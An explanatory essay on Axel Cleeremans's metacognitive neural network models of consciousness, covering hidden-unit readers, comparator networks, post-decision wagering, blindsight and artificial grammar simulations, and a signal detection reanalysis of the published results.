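# Axel Cleeremans's metacognitive neural network models of consciousness

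## The problem: a network that has knowledge but does not know it

Metacognition is cognition about cognition, such as judging whether one's memory is reliable or one's answer was right. Between 2007 and 2012, the cognitive scientist Axel Cleeremans, of the Université libre de Bruxelles, and his co-authors built several small neural networks to show how a system could learn to do this. A first-order network performs a task such as recognising a digit. A second-order network takes the first network's states as input and learns to reproduce them or to judge whether the first network is right.

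Cleeremans holds that being conscious of something involves knowing that one knows it, and that an ordinary neural network, however good at its task, does not know what it knows. Three papers develop metacognitive networks to address this problem. *Consciousness and metarepresentation* (Cleeremans, Timmermans and Pasquali, 2007) sketched the approach on a digit-recognition task. *Know thyself* (Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans, 2010) fitted the networks to data from human experiments, and *Higher order thoughts in action* (Timmermans, Schilbach and colleagues, 2012) compared them with signal detection theory, a statistical account of how people tell a signal from noise.

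That claim depends on how such networks store what they learn. A neural network consists of units, each with a number for its activity, and connections, each with a weight that sets how strongly one unit influences another. In the commonest type, as the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton describes it, a layer of input units carries the raw information, a layer of hidden units responds to the input units, and a layer of output units responds to the hidden ones. The activity of hidden unit $j$ is

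$$h_j = f\left(\sum_i w_{ij}\,x_i\right),$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of input unit $i$, $w_{ij}$ is the weight between the two, and $f$ is typically an S-shaped curve that keeps the result between 0 and 1. The output units do the same sum over the hidden units. In a feedforward network activity runs only in this direction, from input to output.

The weights usually start out random, so the network's first answers are useless. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described a way to improve them. The experimenter supplies the right answer for each training example, and the procedure measures the gap between that answer and the network's output. It then works backwards through the layers to find how much each weight contributed to the gap, and changes each weight slightly in the direction that shrinks it. The learning rate sets the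 size of these changes. The hidden units take on whatever roles reduce the error, without the experimenter specifying what they should represent.

The network's knowledge exists in two forms. The weights store it permanently, and its effects appear briefly as a pattern of activity in the hidden units whenever an input arrives.

### Hinton's family trees

In *Learning Distributed Representations of Concepts*, Hinton (1986) trained a network of this kind on facts about two families, one English and one Italian. Each fact linked two people by a relationship, as in "Maria is the wife of Roberto". The network received the first person and the relationship and had to produce the second person. Each person had their own input unit, so any two people were equally dissimilar in the input.

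After training, some hidden units had become detectors for features that were not in the input, such as nationality and age. If Italians have Italian relatives, a unit that separates the two families rules out everyone in the wrong family. Backpropagation produces such units because they reduce the error.

Cleeremans and colleagues use the example to argue that the network does not know that Maria is Italian. It responds differently to Italians and English people, but it can use this sensitivity to nationality only to complete facts about relatives. It cannot sort the names into two piles, answer a question about where someone comes from, or register that it draws the distinction. Hinton could see the distinction by looking inside the network, but the network cannot inspect itself. Pasquali and colleagues make the same point with a network that predicts the next item in a sequence. Its hidden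 units come to mirror the rules that generate the sequences, but the network can use those rules only to make predictions.

The philosopher Andy Clark and the developmental psychologist Annette Karmiloff-Smith wrote in 1993 that the network's knowledge is in the system but "not yet knowledge to the system", which became the usual way to describe this gap. Cleeremans usually writes "for the system". Other processes can use the procedure as a whole, but they cannot access the pieces of knowledge inside it. Karmiloff-Smith calls the remedy representational redescription, in which the system recodes knowledge built into a skill so that it can put that knowledge to other uses.

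People can also have knowledge they are not conscious of. *Measuring consciousness*, a 2008 review by Seth, Dienes, Cleeremans and colleagues, gives the example of a native speaker who can tell at once that a sentence is ungrammatical but has no idea why. The speaker is conscious of the judgment but not of the grammatical knowledge behind it.

Cleeremans (2011) illustrates what a single network lacks with a network that activates its "9" unit whenever the shape of a 9 appears on its input units. If an experimenter leaves the input blank and imposes on the hidden units the pattern that a 9 normally produces, the network still activates its "9" unit. It has no information it can act on to distinguish seeing a 9 from hallucinating one. To tell the two apart, the system needs another network that has learned which hidden patterns normally go with which inputs, and can therefore detect when a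 hidden pattern occurs without its usual input.

### Higher-order thoughts and the radical plasticity thesis

Higher-order thought theory, which philosophers associate above all with David Rosenthal, links this gap to consciousness. It holds that a mental state is conscious when its owner has a suitable thought about being in it. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Higher-Order Theories of Consciousness* describes the underlying intuition that a state one is wholly unaware of is plainly unconscious. The thought must also arise without conscious inference. Someone who accepts a psychiatrist's conclusion that they are angry with their boss has a thought about their anger, but that thought does not make the anger conscious.

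Rosenthal holds that the higher-order thought that makes a state conscious is normally unconscious itself. If it had to be conscious, it would need a further conscious thought to make it so, which would seem to lead to an infinite regress. The higher-order thought becomes conscious only in introspection, when a third-order thought is about it.

Cleeremans adopts the core of this view and calls the higher-order states metarepresentations, which are representations of other representations in the same system. He also asks why adding a second representation should help if nothing about a representation as such makes it conscious. He replies that metarepresentations inform the agent about its own internal states and so let it learn to understand how it works. This explains how metarepresentations are useful, but not why having them should feel like anything. Cleeremans starts from that puzzle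 when he accepts that experience is more than information processing.

Cleeremans sets two further important conditions: the system must have learned about its representations by itself, and it must care what happens to it. He imagines a thermostat that announces the temperature and its own decisions. He says it would not be conscious, because the reporting is only an added process. He thinks learned preferences for some temperatures over others would go "some way" towards making it conscious.

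In *Consciousness*, Cleeremans (2008) proposes the radical plasticity thesis, which holds that a system that processes information has conscious experience if and only if it has learned about the representations it forms of the world. The 2011 version adds that those representations must have acquired value for the system. Cleeremans sums up the thesis by calling consciousness "the brain's theory about itself". The brain learns this theory unconsciously, by the same mechanisms it uses to learn about everything else.

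The thesis also holds that first-order representations become candidates for consciousness only when they are strong, stable over time and distinct from their competitors. Early in learning they are too weak for the system to pick them out, though they can already slightly influence behaviour. With practice they become strong enough to drive action but not yet reliable enough to do so without supervision, and this is when people are most aware of them. With still more practice they become automatic, and awareness of them becomes optional. These qualities are not enough, however. Some people with damage to the visual cortex can point to objects that they say they cannot see, a condition called blindsight, and healthy people can miss a conspicuous object when their attention is elsewhere. Cleeremans argues that the metarepresentation is missing in such cases.

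Recoding a representation does not produce a metarepresentation. Every layer of a network recodes the layer below it, so if recoding were enough, Hinton's network would already have metarepresentations. Cleeremans, Achoui and colleagues (2019) explain the difference in *Learning to be conscious* using three neurons. If neuron B responds to neuron A, B represents A. A third neuron, C, is needed to represent the fact that B represents A. Only then does that fact, which was implicit in the connection between A and B, become data for the rest of the system.

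Pasquali and colleagues draw a stricter requirement from the psychologists Zoltán Dienes and Josef Perner. A system may represent that a flower is yellow without representing that it knows this, as opposed to guessing or hoping it. Its knowledge is attitude-explicit when it represents both the content and its attitude towards that content. Pasquali and colleagues argue that this requires the system to have access to its first-order knowledge from outside the causal chain that produces the behaviour, and to represent how accurate that knowledge is. They use a second network, which bets on whether the first is correct, to meet both conditions.

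Cleeremans disagrees with Rosenthal about what these metarepresentations are like. Rosenthal's higher-order thoughts are full thoughts, which contain concepts and belong to the person who has them. Cleeremans's metarepresentations need not contain concepts. They can be local, occurring anywhere in the brain, and subpersonal, meaning that they belong to some mechanism inside the person. They are also learned and can become automatic. His example is the feeling of intending to move. One motor region, the supplementary motor area, is regularly active before another, the primary motor cortex. He proposes that if the brain learns and represents this regularity, the person experiences activity in the first region as an intention, even without having heard of either region.

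This makes the theory much easier to model. Nobody knows how to build a small network that has the thought "I am now seeing red", but a network that learns regularities in another network's activity is easy to build. This kind of metarepresentation is much simpler than such a thought, so a reader who found Rosenthal plausible because conscious people can think about their own minds may not have the same reason to accept this version.

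### Measuring whether people know that they know

Testing such models against people requires a measure of awareness. Psychologists distinguish type I decisions, which are about the world ("the light was on the left"), from type II decisions, which are about whether a type I decision was right. Objective measures use only type I decisions and test whether the person does better than chance. By this standard, a blindsight patient who points correctly would count as seeing consciously, even though the patient denies seeing anything. Subjective measures add a type II report, usually a confidence rating, and compare it with the accuracy of the type I decisions.

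There are two standard ways to interpret the result. The guessing criterion looks only at trials where people say they are guessing. Suppose someone chooses between left and right a hundred times, says "I'm guessing" on forty of the trials, and is right on twenty-eight of those forty. Chance would give about twenty, so the surplus, if statistically significant, is evidence of unconscious knowledge. The zero-correlation criterion compares confidence with accuracy across all the trials. If the person is right no more often when confident than when unsure, the knowledge behind the choices is unconscious. If accuracy rises with confidence, at least some of that knowledge is conscious.

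People's reports are a weak measure of their awareness. Navindra Persaud and his co-authors complained, in a passage quoted by Bownds (2007) in *Objective measurement of awareness*, that people may deny awareness merely because the question does not match how they think they reached their decision. Persaud, Peter McLeod and Alan Cowey proposed replacing the report with a bet, in a 2007 paper that "made a splash", according to Scientific American's *Betting on Consciousness*. In post-decision wagering, a person makes a decision and then stakes a small or large sum on it, winning the stake if the decision is correct and losing it if not (Persaud, 2009, *Post-decision wagering*). A wager is advantageous if it is high on a correct decision or low on a wrong one. In three different tasks, Persaud and his colleagues found that people performed above chance but failed to wager advantageously, presumably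 because they did not know that they were right.

The method is attractive because money gives people a reason to reveal what they know. It also needs no verbal report, so experimenters can use it with children and animals. Persaud and his colleagues called it a direct and objective measure of awareness, and that claim drew most of the criticism.

Seth (2008) objects in *Post-decision wagering measures metacognitive content, not sensory consciousness* that a bet shows what people think of their own decision. Someone might have a vivid experience and misjudge how well they used it. Whether this matters depends on one's theory, as Seth and colleagues acknowledge. Higher-order theorists hold that some metacognitive content is part of what makes any state conscious, so for them it is an appropriate thing to measure. For everyone else, a failure to bet well does not show that experience was absent.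 More betting data cannot settle this neutrally, because the disagreement is over what the data are evidence of.

A more practical difficulty is that cautious people may bet low even when they think they are probably right. Let $p$ be a person's own estimate of the chance that they are right. A bet of size $s$ then has an expected value of $(2p-1)s$, which is positive whenever $p$ exceeds one half, so someone out to maximise winnings should bet high on even the faintest hunch. Anyone who bets low at $p = 0.6$ is avoiding risk, and their low bet is weak evidence of what they know. A steady dislike of risk is tolerable, because the zero-correlation criterion tests only whether high bets go with correct answers more often than low ones do. Seth and colleagues grant this, but add that a bias that varies from trial to trial will still obscure the result. The criterion also fails for people who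 always bet low or always bet high, because their stakes show no relation to accuracy, whatever they are aware of.

Seth and colleagues also thought it entirely possible that people could learn unconsciously to bet well, and so win money while sincerely believing they were guessing, though nobody had shown this when they wrote. Wagers, like confidence ratings, test only whether the judgment is conscious. The native speaker from earlier would bet heavily, and correctly, on which sentences are grammatical, with no conscious access to the grammar.

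Even a low bet is ambiguous. Timmermans and colleagues observe that a person who says "guess" means that their answer could be right or wrong, not that it was wrong. In a task with two options, a guesser is right half the time, so about half of their low bets land on correct answers and count as poor wagers. Someone whose low bets fell only on errors would not be guessing, because they would know when they had gone wrong.

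Cleeremans's own position is milder than Persaud's. Cleeremans and colleagues wrote in 2007 that wagering, whatever else it measures, reflects how sensitive an agent is to its own internal states, which is the ability they wanted to model. Wagering was also convenient to model, because a bet needs only two output units, one for high and one for low, and the correct bet depends on whether the first-order network was right. Cleeremans concedes that in a network built this way there is no real difference between wagering and expressing confidence, so the dispute over which is the better measure does not affect the models. Seth's objection does affect them, and Pasquali and colleagues offer their mechanism as a basic principle of metacognition without claiming that it is sufficient, or even necessary, for awareness in general.

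## Networks that read another network's hidden units

The simplest way to give one network access to another is to pass the first network's hidden pattern to the second. Timmermans and colleagues call a second-order network that receives this pattern a hidden-unit reader. Its only input is the hidden pattern that the first-order network produces from the stimulus, so it can learn only from what that pattern preserves. Cleeremans and colleagues built two such readers for digit recognition in 2007, and Pasquali and colleagues built another in 2010 to model people playing a card game.

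### Reproducing the first network's state

In the first digit simulation, the first-order network had 20 input units for the shape of a digit, 5 hidden units and 10 output units, one for each digit. After each digit, the simulation copied the activity of the 5 hidden units onto the 5 input units of the second-order network. The second-order network had either 5 or 10 hidden units and 35 output units, one for each unit of the first-order network, and had to reproduce that network's input, hidden and output activity.

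An epoch was one pass through all ten digits. Cleeremans and colleagues trained five networks of each size for 1,000 epochs, with a learning rate of 0.1 and a momentum of 0.9, which carries part of each weight change over into the next. They tracked learning with an error proportion,

$$P(t) = \frac{E(t)}{E(0)},$$

where $E(t)$ is the root-mean-square gap between a network's outputs and their targets in epoch $t$, and $E(0)$ is the same gap before any training. A value of 1 means no improvement, and 0 means no remaining error.

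The first-order network improved faster at first. After 50 to 100 epochs the second-order network overtook it, while the first-order network's error proportion was still at least 0.40. The difference then shrank, and the first-order network eventually regained its lead over the second-order network with 5 hidden units.

Cleeremans and colleagues attribute the crossover to the stability of the hidden patterns. Early in training these patterns keep changing, so the second-order network has nothing consistent to learn from. Once they settle, the second-order network can extract information about the whole first-order network that the first-order network cannot itself use. They suggest that, in terms of awareness, some knowledge becomes available to metarepresentation early in learning, before the system has mastered the task.

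The crossover is weak evidence for this because each network's error is given as a proportion of its own starting value, so the two proportions are not comparable. Suppose the first-order network's error falls from 0.50 to 0.20 and the second-order network's falls from 0.60 to 0.21. The proportions are then 0.40 and 0.35, so the second-order network appears to be ahead even though its error is larger.

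The second-order network also has some very easy targets. Five of the 35 are its own inputs, which it only has to pass through. Another ten are the first-order network's outputs, which depend on those same five numbers through a single layer of weights. The second-order network has to reproduce these outputs even when they are wrong, as when the first-order network classifies a 7 as a 1. Only the 20 input units require it to reconstruct an earlier layer, and since there are only ten shapes, it could memorise which shape goes with which hidden pattern.

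The simulation shows that the hidden pattern contains information about the stimulus that the first-order network cannot express, because it can only name digits. The second-order network still cannot distinguish seeing a 9 from hallucinating one, because it receives only the hidden pattern and has no actual input to check it against. Cleeremans and colleagues propose a second network that receives both, but they did not simulate it here.

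### Betting on the digits

In the second digit simulation, the second-order network bet on whether the first-order network was right. The first-order network had 7 input units, one for each bar of a digital-watch numeral, 100 hidden units and 10 output units. Its hidden units fed 100 hidden units in the second-order network, which fed two output units, one for a high bet and one for a low bet.

The first-order network had a learning rate of 0.15. The second-order network had a rate of 0.1 in a "high awareness" condition and $10^{-7}$ in a "low awareness" condition. The lower rate barely changes the weights over the 200 epochs of training, so the low-awareness network hardly learns to bet, although its bets can still change as the hidden patterns it receives change. The condition names are based on the assumption that awareness consists in learning about one's own states, which the simulation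 does not test.

Cleeremans and colleagues averaged the results of ten networks. The first-order network improved gradually, but in both conditions the betting got worse for about 40 epochs before it got better. At the low point, half the bets were advantageous, which is chance level, and the first-order network was right about half the time. The second-order networks mostly bet low in the early epochs, when most answers were wrong, and high later, when most were right. Cleeremans and colleagues call epoch 40 the network's "most doubtful moment", when no strategy can work. They suggest that the network then stops following the safe policy of betting low and searches the hidden patterns for a way to separate right answers from wrong ones.

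Some arithmetic shows how little of this the curve requires. Let $a$ be the share of digits that the first-order network gets right, $h_R$ the share of right answers that receive a high bet, and $h_W$ the share of wrong answers that do. The share of advantageous bets is

$$A = a\,h_R + (1-a)(1-h_W).$$

A network that cannot distinguish right answers from wrong ones bets high equally often on both, so $h_R = h_W$. When $a$ is one half, $A$ is then also one half, however often the network bets high. If it always bets low, $A$ equals $1-a$, which falls from 90% when the first-order network is guessing among ten digits to 50% when the first-order network is right half the time. If it always bets high, $A$ equals $a$, which rises from 50% as the first-order network improves further. A network that switched from always betting low to always betting high when $a$ reached 50% would therefore produce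 the same fall and rise. The switch would depend only on the first-order network's overall accuracy, not on which answers were right.

There is in fact a strategy that works at epoch 40. When $a$ is one half, the formula becomes

$$A = \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}(h_R - h_W),$$

so a network that bet high on 80% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones would make advantageous bets 80% of the time. Betting at chance level means that the networks could not yet tell the two apart. They may have learned to do so later, but the rise in the curve is poor evidence of it, because betting high on everything also pays once most answers are right. Separate values for $h_R$ and $h_W$ would settle the matter, but Cleeremans and colleagues report only the combined share.

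They compare the improvement in both simulations to the growth of expertise, in which people first learn implicitly and gain explicit knowledge later. A switch from low bets to high ones would model only learning that one has become good at a task. People can know that without knowing which of their answers are wrong.

### The Iowa Gambling task

Pasquali and colleagues tested a network that reads another network's hidden units against human data from the Iowa Gambling task. Players repeatedly take a card from one of four decks, and each card wins or loses money. Some decks offer small rewards but are profitable in the long run, while others offer larger rewards with penalties that outweigh them. In the version that Persaud and his colleagues used, players also bet high or low on each card before turning it over.

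Psychologists had disagreed about when players understand what they are doing. As Persaud recounts, Antoine Bechara and his colleagues asked open-ended questions and concluded that people choose good decks before they know why. Tiago Maia and James McClelland asked more quantitative questions and concluded that people who chose well were aware of their strategy. Betting offered a way to study players' awareness without asking them about it.

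Players usually turned over at least 30 cards from the good decks before they bet aggressively, according to Scientific American. In a variant, Persaud and his colleagues stopped the game every tenth trial to ask specific questions, such as how much the player expected to win on average from ten cards of a particular deck. The questions removed the gap between choosing well and betting well, without affecting how well people chose. Persaud concludes that questions can change the awareness they are supposed to measure, which would explain why the earlier studies disagreed. In *Metacognitive Networks and Measures of Consciousness*, Pasquali, Timmermans and Cleeremans (2009) raise the simpler possibility that the questions gave players clues about how to bet.

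Dislike of risk could also produce a lag, because a cautious player may choose a deck they only slightly prefer but not bet high on it until they are surer. Such a player could be fully aware of how sure they were at every stage.

For the simulation, Pasquali and colleagues trained two sets of 15 networks. The first-order network's most active output unit determined which deck it chose, and the network learned from the win or loss that followed. Its hidden units fed the hidden units of the second-order network, which again led to two betting units. The second-order network learned at the same time as the first, coming to bet high when the chosen card brought a reward and low when it brought a penalty.

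The questions had changed people's betting but not their choice of decks, so Pasquali and colleagues varied only the second-order network's learning rate. They set it low in a "Low Consciousness" condition and high in a "High Consciousness" condition. Good betting lagged behind good deck choice at the low rate but followed it closely at the high rate, as it did in the people who answered questions.

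The curves match in shape, but the experimenters chose the setting that produces this match. Almost any network will lag if it learns slowly enough. The simulation shows that two learning processes running at different speeds are enough to produce the human pattern, but not why answering questions should speed one of them up.

Pasquali and colleagues also warn that the task is a poor test of awareness. When players turn a card over, they learn whether their bet was good as well as whether the deck paid. They could use this feedback to improve their betting unconsciously, as they may do with their choice of decks. Pasquali and colleagues (2009) therefore class betting as an objective measure in this task, but as a subjective one in tasks where the bettor has to draw on independent access to their own knowledge. They think this difference explains why wagering has been so controversial.

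The warning also weakens the original finding. If people can learn to bet well without awareness, a delay in betting well may mean only that this unconscious learning is slower, and they need not become aware of anything when the delay ends. The bet in this game is also about the decks, specifically whether a card will pay. A network can learn to predict that from its hidden patterns, like any other regularity, without representing anything about itself. "High Consciousness" is a misleading name for the condition, since Pasquali and colleagues hold that the knowledge in this kind of network need not be conscious.

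### Whether the reader is independent

In 2007, Cleeremans and colleagues described their second-order networks as "wholly independent" of the first-order network's causal chain, the steps that lead from the stimulus to the answer. The same three researchers had changed their view by 2009, when Pasquali and colleagues wrote that the gambling network had only "dependent access" to its first-order knowledge. In 2010 they placed its metarepresentations inside the causal chain. Timmermans and colleagues later classed both the 2007 design and the gambling network as strictly hierarchical, because the same hidden patterns determine both the answer and the judgment about it.

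Both descriptions fit, depending on what independence means. The second-order network does not contribute to the answer, so the first-order network would name the same digit without it. But the second-order network gets all its information from the hidden units that produce the answer, so a fault in those units can corrupt both the answer and the bet. The later papers deal with the second-order network's dependence on those units.

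It matters to them because they require attitude-explicit knowledge to be accessible from outside the causal chain. Dienes and Perner place such knowledge at the top of several levels. A system may represent only a property, such as yellow. At higher levels it also represents that a particular flower is yellow, then that this is a fact and not merely a possibility, and finally that it knows this fact. Cleeremans counts knowledge as fully conscious only at the top level. Knowledge is content-explicit when the system represents what it knows but not necessarily its attitude towards that content. Pasquali and colleagues argue that a network that reads another network's hidden units can make knowledge content-explicit but not attitude-explicit, because it does not represent how accurate the knowledge is.

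The strongest objection to these networks is that their learning doesn't generalize. The gambling network learns which hidden patterns go with winning cards, much as a digit network learns which shapes go with the answer 9. Its bets would be useless if it read a different network with different hidden patterns. People, however, can judge their confidence in a new task without learning from scratch how to do so.

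Causal dependence alone is a weaker reason, because a fuel gauge depends on the tank it measures and still indicates how full the tank is. Similarly, a network that reads hidden units could carry information about accuracy if its bets reliably distinguished right answers from wrong ones. Pasquali and colleagues make it a core assumption that causal independence is necessary. Their simulations do not test this assumption, because they use different designs for different tasks. The gambling task uses the hidden-unit reader, and the other tasks use a design that compares the first-order network's input with its output.

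Pasquali and colleagues suggest that networks that read another network's hidden units may represent an early stage of development. A brain could first learn from feedback to judge its performance on many separate tasks, then gradually acquire knowledge of its own accuracy that no longer depends on any one task. They consider this "most probable", but they did not simulate the transition.

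## Networks that compare input with output: blindsight and artificial grammar

A network that receives only another network's hidden-unit activations has nothing to compare them with. To simulate two other experiments by Persaud and his colleagues, Pasquali and colleagues gave the second-order network both the input and the output of the first-order network. The second-order network's middle layer is a comparator, in which each unit holds the difference between an input unit and the matching output unit.

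### How the comparator works

The subtraction requires input and output in the same format, so the first-order network is an autoassociator, which learns to reproduce its input on its output units. The simulation takes the most active output unit as the network's decision. If each unit stands for a place where a light can appear, the decision is the place with the most active unit.

Comparator unit $i$ then holds

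$$e_i = x_i - y_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the activity of input unit $i$ and $y_i$ that of output unit $i$. The connections into the comparator are fixed, so this step involves no learning. The two betting units each take a weighted sum of the differences, and the more active unit determines the bet. The second-order network learns only these last weights.

In an invented example with three possible positions, let $S = e_1 + e_2 + e_3$. If the low-bet unit receives $S$ and the high-bet unit receives $0.5 - S$, the network bets high whenever $S$ is below 0.25.

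| Light at position 1 | Input | Output | Differences | $S$ | Answer | Bet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 1, 0, 0 | 0.9, 0.1, 0 | 0.1, −0.1, 0 | 0 | 1 (right) | High |
| Faint, in noise | 0.6, 0.5, 0.4 | 0.2, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.2, 0.3 | 0.9 | 2 (wrong) | Low |
| Clear, but misplaced | 1, 0, 0 | 0.2, 0.8, 0 | 0.8, −0.8, 0 | 0 | 2 (wrong) | High |

In the last row, a large positive error and a large negative one cancel out, which is a weakness of adding signed differences. Other weights would detect this mistake but miss the reverse one, in which a light at position 2 produces the answer 1, because the differences are then the same numbers with opposite signs. No weighted sum can detect both mistakes and still produce a high bet when there is no error. The method works only to the extent that the network's errors tend to go in one direction.

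The comparator solves Cleeremans's problem of the hallucinated 9, because the differences are large when the output shows a 9 and the input is blank. But it compares the output only with the input, not with the world. If noise in the input happens to look like a light and the network reproduces it faithfully, the differences are small even though there was no light.

### Betting on blindsight

Persaud and his colleagues tested GY, a man with damage to his visual cortex who reports seeing nothing on his right side. He guessed where a stimulus was and then bet on his guess. The stakes were £1 or 50p, according to Scientific American. With faint stimuli on his blind side, GY was right 74% of the time but bet high on only 18% of trials. At those stakes, he would have won about £27 per hundred guesses, compared with £48 if he had always bet £1. With clear stimuli, he was right 90% of the time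 and bet high on 74% of trials.

Pasquali and colleagues trained 15 networks to tell stimulus positions apart and to bet on their answers at the same time. They then tested the networks on the training patterns, which represented clear stimuli, and on the same patterns with more noise, which represented faint ones. They degraded the input instead of imitating brain damage by cutting the connections between the two networks, because cutting them would obviously have separated performance from betting.

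The noise barely affected accuracy, which fell from 80% to 78.5%, but advantageous wagers fell from 66% to 48.5%. GY's figures were 80% for clear stimuli and 32% for faint ones. Pasquali and colleagues describe 48.5% as chance level and conclude that the simulation closely captures the human results.

However, chance is not 50% here. The noisy networks were right on 78.5% of trials and bet high on 31%, so bets with no relation to accuracy would have been advantageous on about 39% of trials:

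$$0.785 \times 0.31 + 0.215 \times 0.69 \approx 0.39.$$

The networks did about nine points better than that. Their answers were right 94% of the time when they bet high and 72% when they bet low. With faint stimuli, GY was slightly more accurate when he bet low (76%) than when he bet high (67%). By the zero-correlation criterion, GY's knowledge was unconscious, but the networks' knowledge was at least partly conscious, even though this condition was supposed to model unconscious knowledge.

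The human result may be partly due to accuracy, since GY was right less often with faint stimuli than with clear ones. Rausch, Hellmann and Zehetleitner (2021), in *Modelling visibility judgments using models of decision confidence*, cite a later study of blindsight wagering by Persaud and colleagues, in which bets were as large on the blind side as on the intact side when performance was equal on both.

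### Betting on artificial grammar

An artificial grammar is a small set of rules for which letters may follow which. In a typical experiment, people memorise strings that obey the rules, without being told that the rules exist, and then judge whether new strings are grammatical. The survey *Unconscious knowledge* cites an experiment in which people classified 65% of strings correctly on trials where they said they were literally guessing.

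In the version by Persaud and his colleagues, people first classified strings and bet on their answers without knowing the rules (the implicit condition). The experimenters then told them the rules and had them continue (the explicit condition). Knowing the rules would also have made people more accurate, so the experimenters showed the strings more briefly to hold accuracy down, and betting still improved.

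For the simulation, Pasquali and colleagues wanted a betting skill that did not depend on any particular task. They first trained the networks on random patterns. The first-order network learned only half of these patterns, and the second-order network learned to bet high when input and output matched and low when they did not. They then reset the first-order network to its starting weights, froze the betting weights and began training on the grammar. This answers the main objection to the hidden-unit reader, because the betting transfers to material that the second-order network was not trained on.

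Pasquali and colleagues could not tell a network the rules of a grammar, so they varied how long the networks trained on the strings. One set of 15 networks trained briefly, for the implicit condition, and another set trained for longer, for the explicit condition. After short training, the networks classified 72% of strings correctly and wagered advantageously on 56% of trials. After long training, these figures rose to 98% and 65%.

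After long training, the networks wagered much worse than they would have by always betting high. They were right 98% of the time, so that strategy would have made 98% of their wagers advantageous, but they bet low on about a third of their right answers. People do not bet perfectly either, but in the explicit condition 72.6% of their wagers were advantageous, less than a percentage point below what they would have scored by always betting high.

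The pre-training may explain the shortfall. It rewarded high bets when output matched input, which works well for grammatical strings. But if the first-order network rejects an ungrammatical string by failing to reproduce it, a correct rejection produces a mismatch, and the second-order network has learned to bet low on mismatches. Its bets would then reflect how well the first-order network reproduced the string rather than whether it classified the string correctly.

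The simulation also lets accuracy rise in the explicit condition, which the experiment prevented. People's accuracy was 80.5% in the implicit condition and about 73% in the explicit one, while the networks' accuracy rose by 26 points. In the 2009 version, Pasquali and colleagues left the human figures for the explicit condition blank and declined to compare their results with it for this reason. The 2010 paper fills in the figures by extrapolating from a supplementary graph. The second-order network is the same in both conditions, so any improvement in its betting comes from a more skilled first-order network.

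### Separating sensitivity from caution

Advantageous wagers mix two things: how well someone can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and how willing they are to bet high. Signal detection theory separates them. It calls the ability to tell two cases apart sensitivity, written $d'$, and the amount of evidence required before answering one way the criterion, written $c$. Type I and type II decisions each have their own sensitivity and criterion. For type II decisions these are

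$$d'_2 = z(h_R) - z(h_W), \qquad c_2 = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(h_R) + z(h_W)\right].$$

As before, $h_R$ and $h_W$ are the shares of right and wrong answers that receive a high bet. The function $z$ converts a share into standard deviations from the mean of a bell curve, so $z(0.5) = 0$ and $z(0.84)$ is about 1. When $d'_2$ is zero, the bets carry no information about accuracy. A positive $c_2$ means a bias against high bets.

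The percentages Pasquali and colleagues published are enough to calculate both. In the table below, the first two columns of figures come from their results, and the other three are calculated from them. "Unrelated bets" is the share of advantageous wagers to expect if the same number of high bets were placed without regard to accuracy.

| Case | Right answers | Advantageous wagers | Unrelated bets | $d'_2$ | $c_2$ |
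|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GY, faint stimuli | 74% | 32% | 35% | −0.25 | 0.86 |
| GY, clear stimuli | 90% | 80% | 69% | 1.68 | 0.00 |
| Networks, noisy input | 78.5% | 48.5% | 39% | 0.99 | 0.83 |
| Networks, clear input | 80% | 66% | 53% | 1.09 | 0.21 |
| People, implicit grammar | 80.5% | 49% | 45% | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| People, explicit grammar | 73.3% | 72.6% | 55% | 1.20 | 0.00 |
| Networks, short training | 72% | 56% | 48% | 0.53 | 0.25 |
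| Networks, long training | 98% | 65% | 63% | 1.05 | 0.15 |

In blindsight, the networks behave differently from the patient, GY. As stimuli go from faint to clear, GY's sensitivity rises from slightly below zero to 1.68, and he becomes less cautious. The networks' sensitivity hardly rises, and almost all of the change is in their criterion. Noise makes the networks cautious, but they can still tell their right answers from their wrong ones, which GY could not do with faint stimuli.

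The grammar results fit better, since sensitivity rises in both people and networks. But the value of 1.05 after long training depends on the 2% of answers that were wrong, a quarter of which received high bets, so a small change in those bets would change it considerably. People's sensitivity is also above zero in the implicit condition, which suggests that they had some awareness of when they were right. *Absence of advantageous wagering does not mean that awareness is fully abolished* (2010) criticises the original analysis on this point, arguing that Persaud and his colleagues' chi-square test cannot accommodate partial independence between accuracy and wagering.

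Timmermans and colleagues ran their own signal detection analysis in 2012. They repeated both simulations, testing the networks after every block of training to track how the measures changed with learning. In the grammar task, type I sensitivity rose steadily from zero, and type II sensitivity also rose, but to a lower level. The betting weights were frozen throughout, so the second-order network improved only because the first-order network it monitored had improved.

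The blindsight networks took about 30 blocks to learn to detect anything. Around that time, type I sensitivity was still near zero, but type II sensitivity was at its peak and the networks were very willing to bet high. Type II sensitivity then fell to a moderate level, and the networks bet more cautiously. When Timmermans and colleagues added noise at the end of training, sensitivity was preserved but the criterion was highly conservative, as the table shows.

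They acknowledge that this differs from Persaud's data, in which sensitivity itself dropped. They attribute the drop to offering only two stakes, and cite work by Morten Overgaard and others, including Cleeremans, that used graded scales with several steps. On such scales, patients had preserved sensitivity and a very conservative criterion, as the networks do.

If that is right, the networks may describe blindsight better than the original experiment did. But the networks also had only two stakes, and their sensitivity did not appear to drop. If a two-way choice hides sensitivity in patients, a faithful model of those patients should show the same apparent loss when given the same choice. The simulation therefore cannot both closely fit Persaud's data and support the view that those data are misleading.

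### One signal, two channels or a hierarchy

Including a comparator also commits the model to one side of a dispute about where confidence comes from. In the simplest signal detection account, a single signal determines both the answer and the confidence in it. For example, if a string's familiarity is measured from 0 to 100, a person might call it grammatical above 50 and feel confident above 70 or below 30. Confidence then depends only on how far the familiarity is from 50.

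Two-channel models, also called dual-route models, base confidence on a different stream of information from the one that drives the answer. In hierarchical models, a first stage determines the answer and passes its information to a second stage, which judges it. Pasquali and colleagues thought their simulations favoured two routes. The first-order network's most active output unit determines its answer, while the bet depends on how closely the network's output matches its input, so a strong signal alone does not produce a high bet.

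Timmermans and colleagues report that Brian Maniscalco and Hakwan Lau compared all three types of model and found that hierarchical models fitted best. In these models, some of the first stage's information decays before the second stage can use it. Timmermans and colleagues object that signal detection models describe behaviour without explaining how the brain sets its criteria, whereas their own networks learn to set them. This is a fair reason to want a learning model, but it doesn't refute Maniscalco and Lau's result, because Timmermans and colleagues did not fit their networks to the same data.

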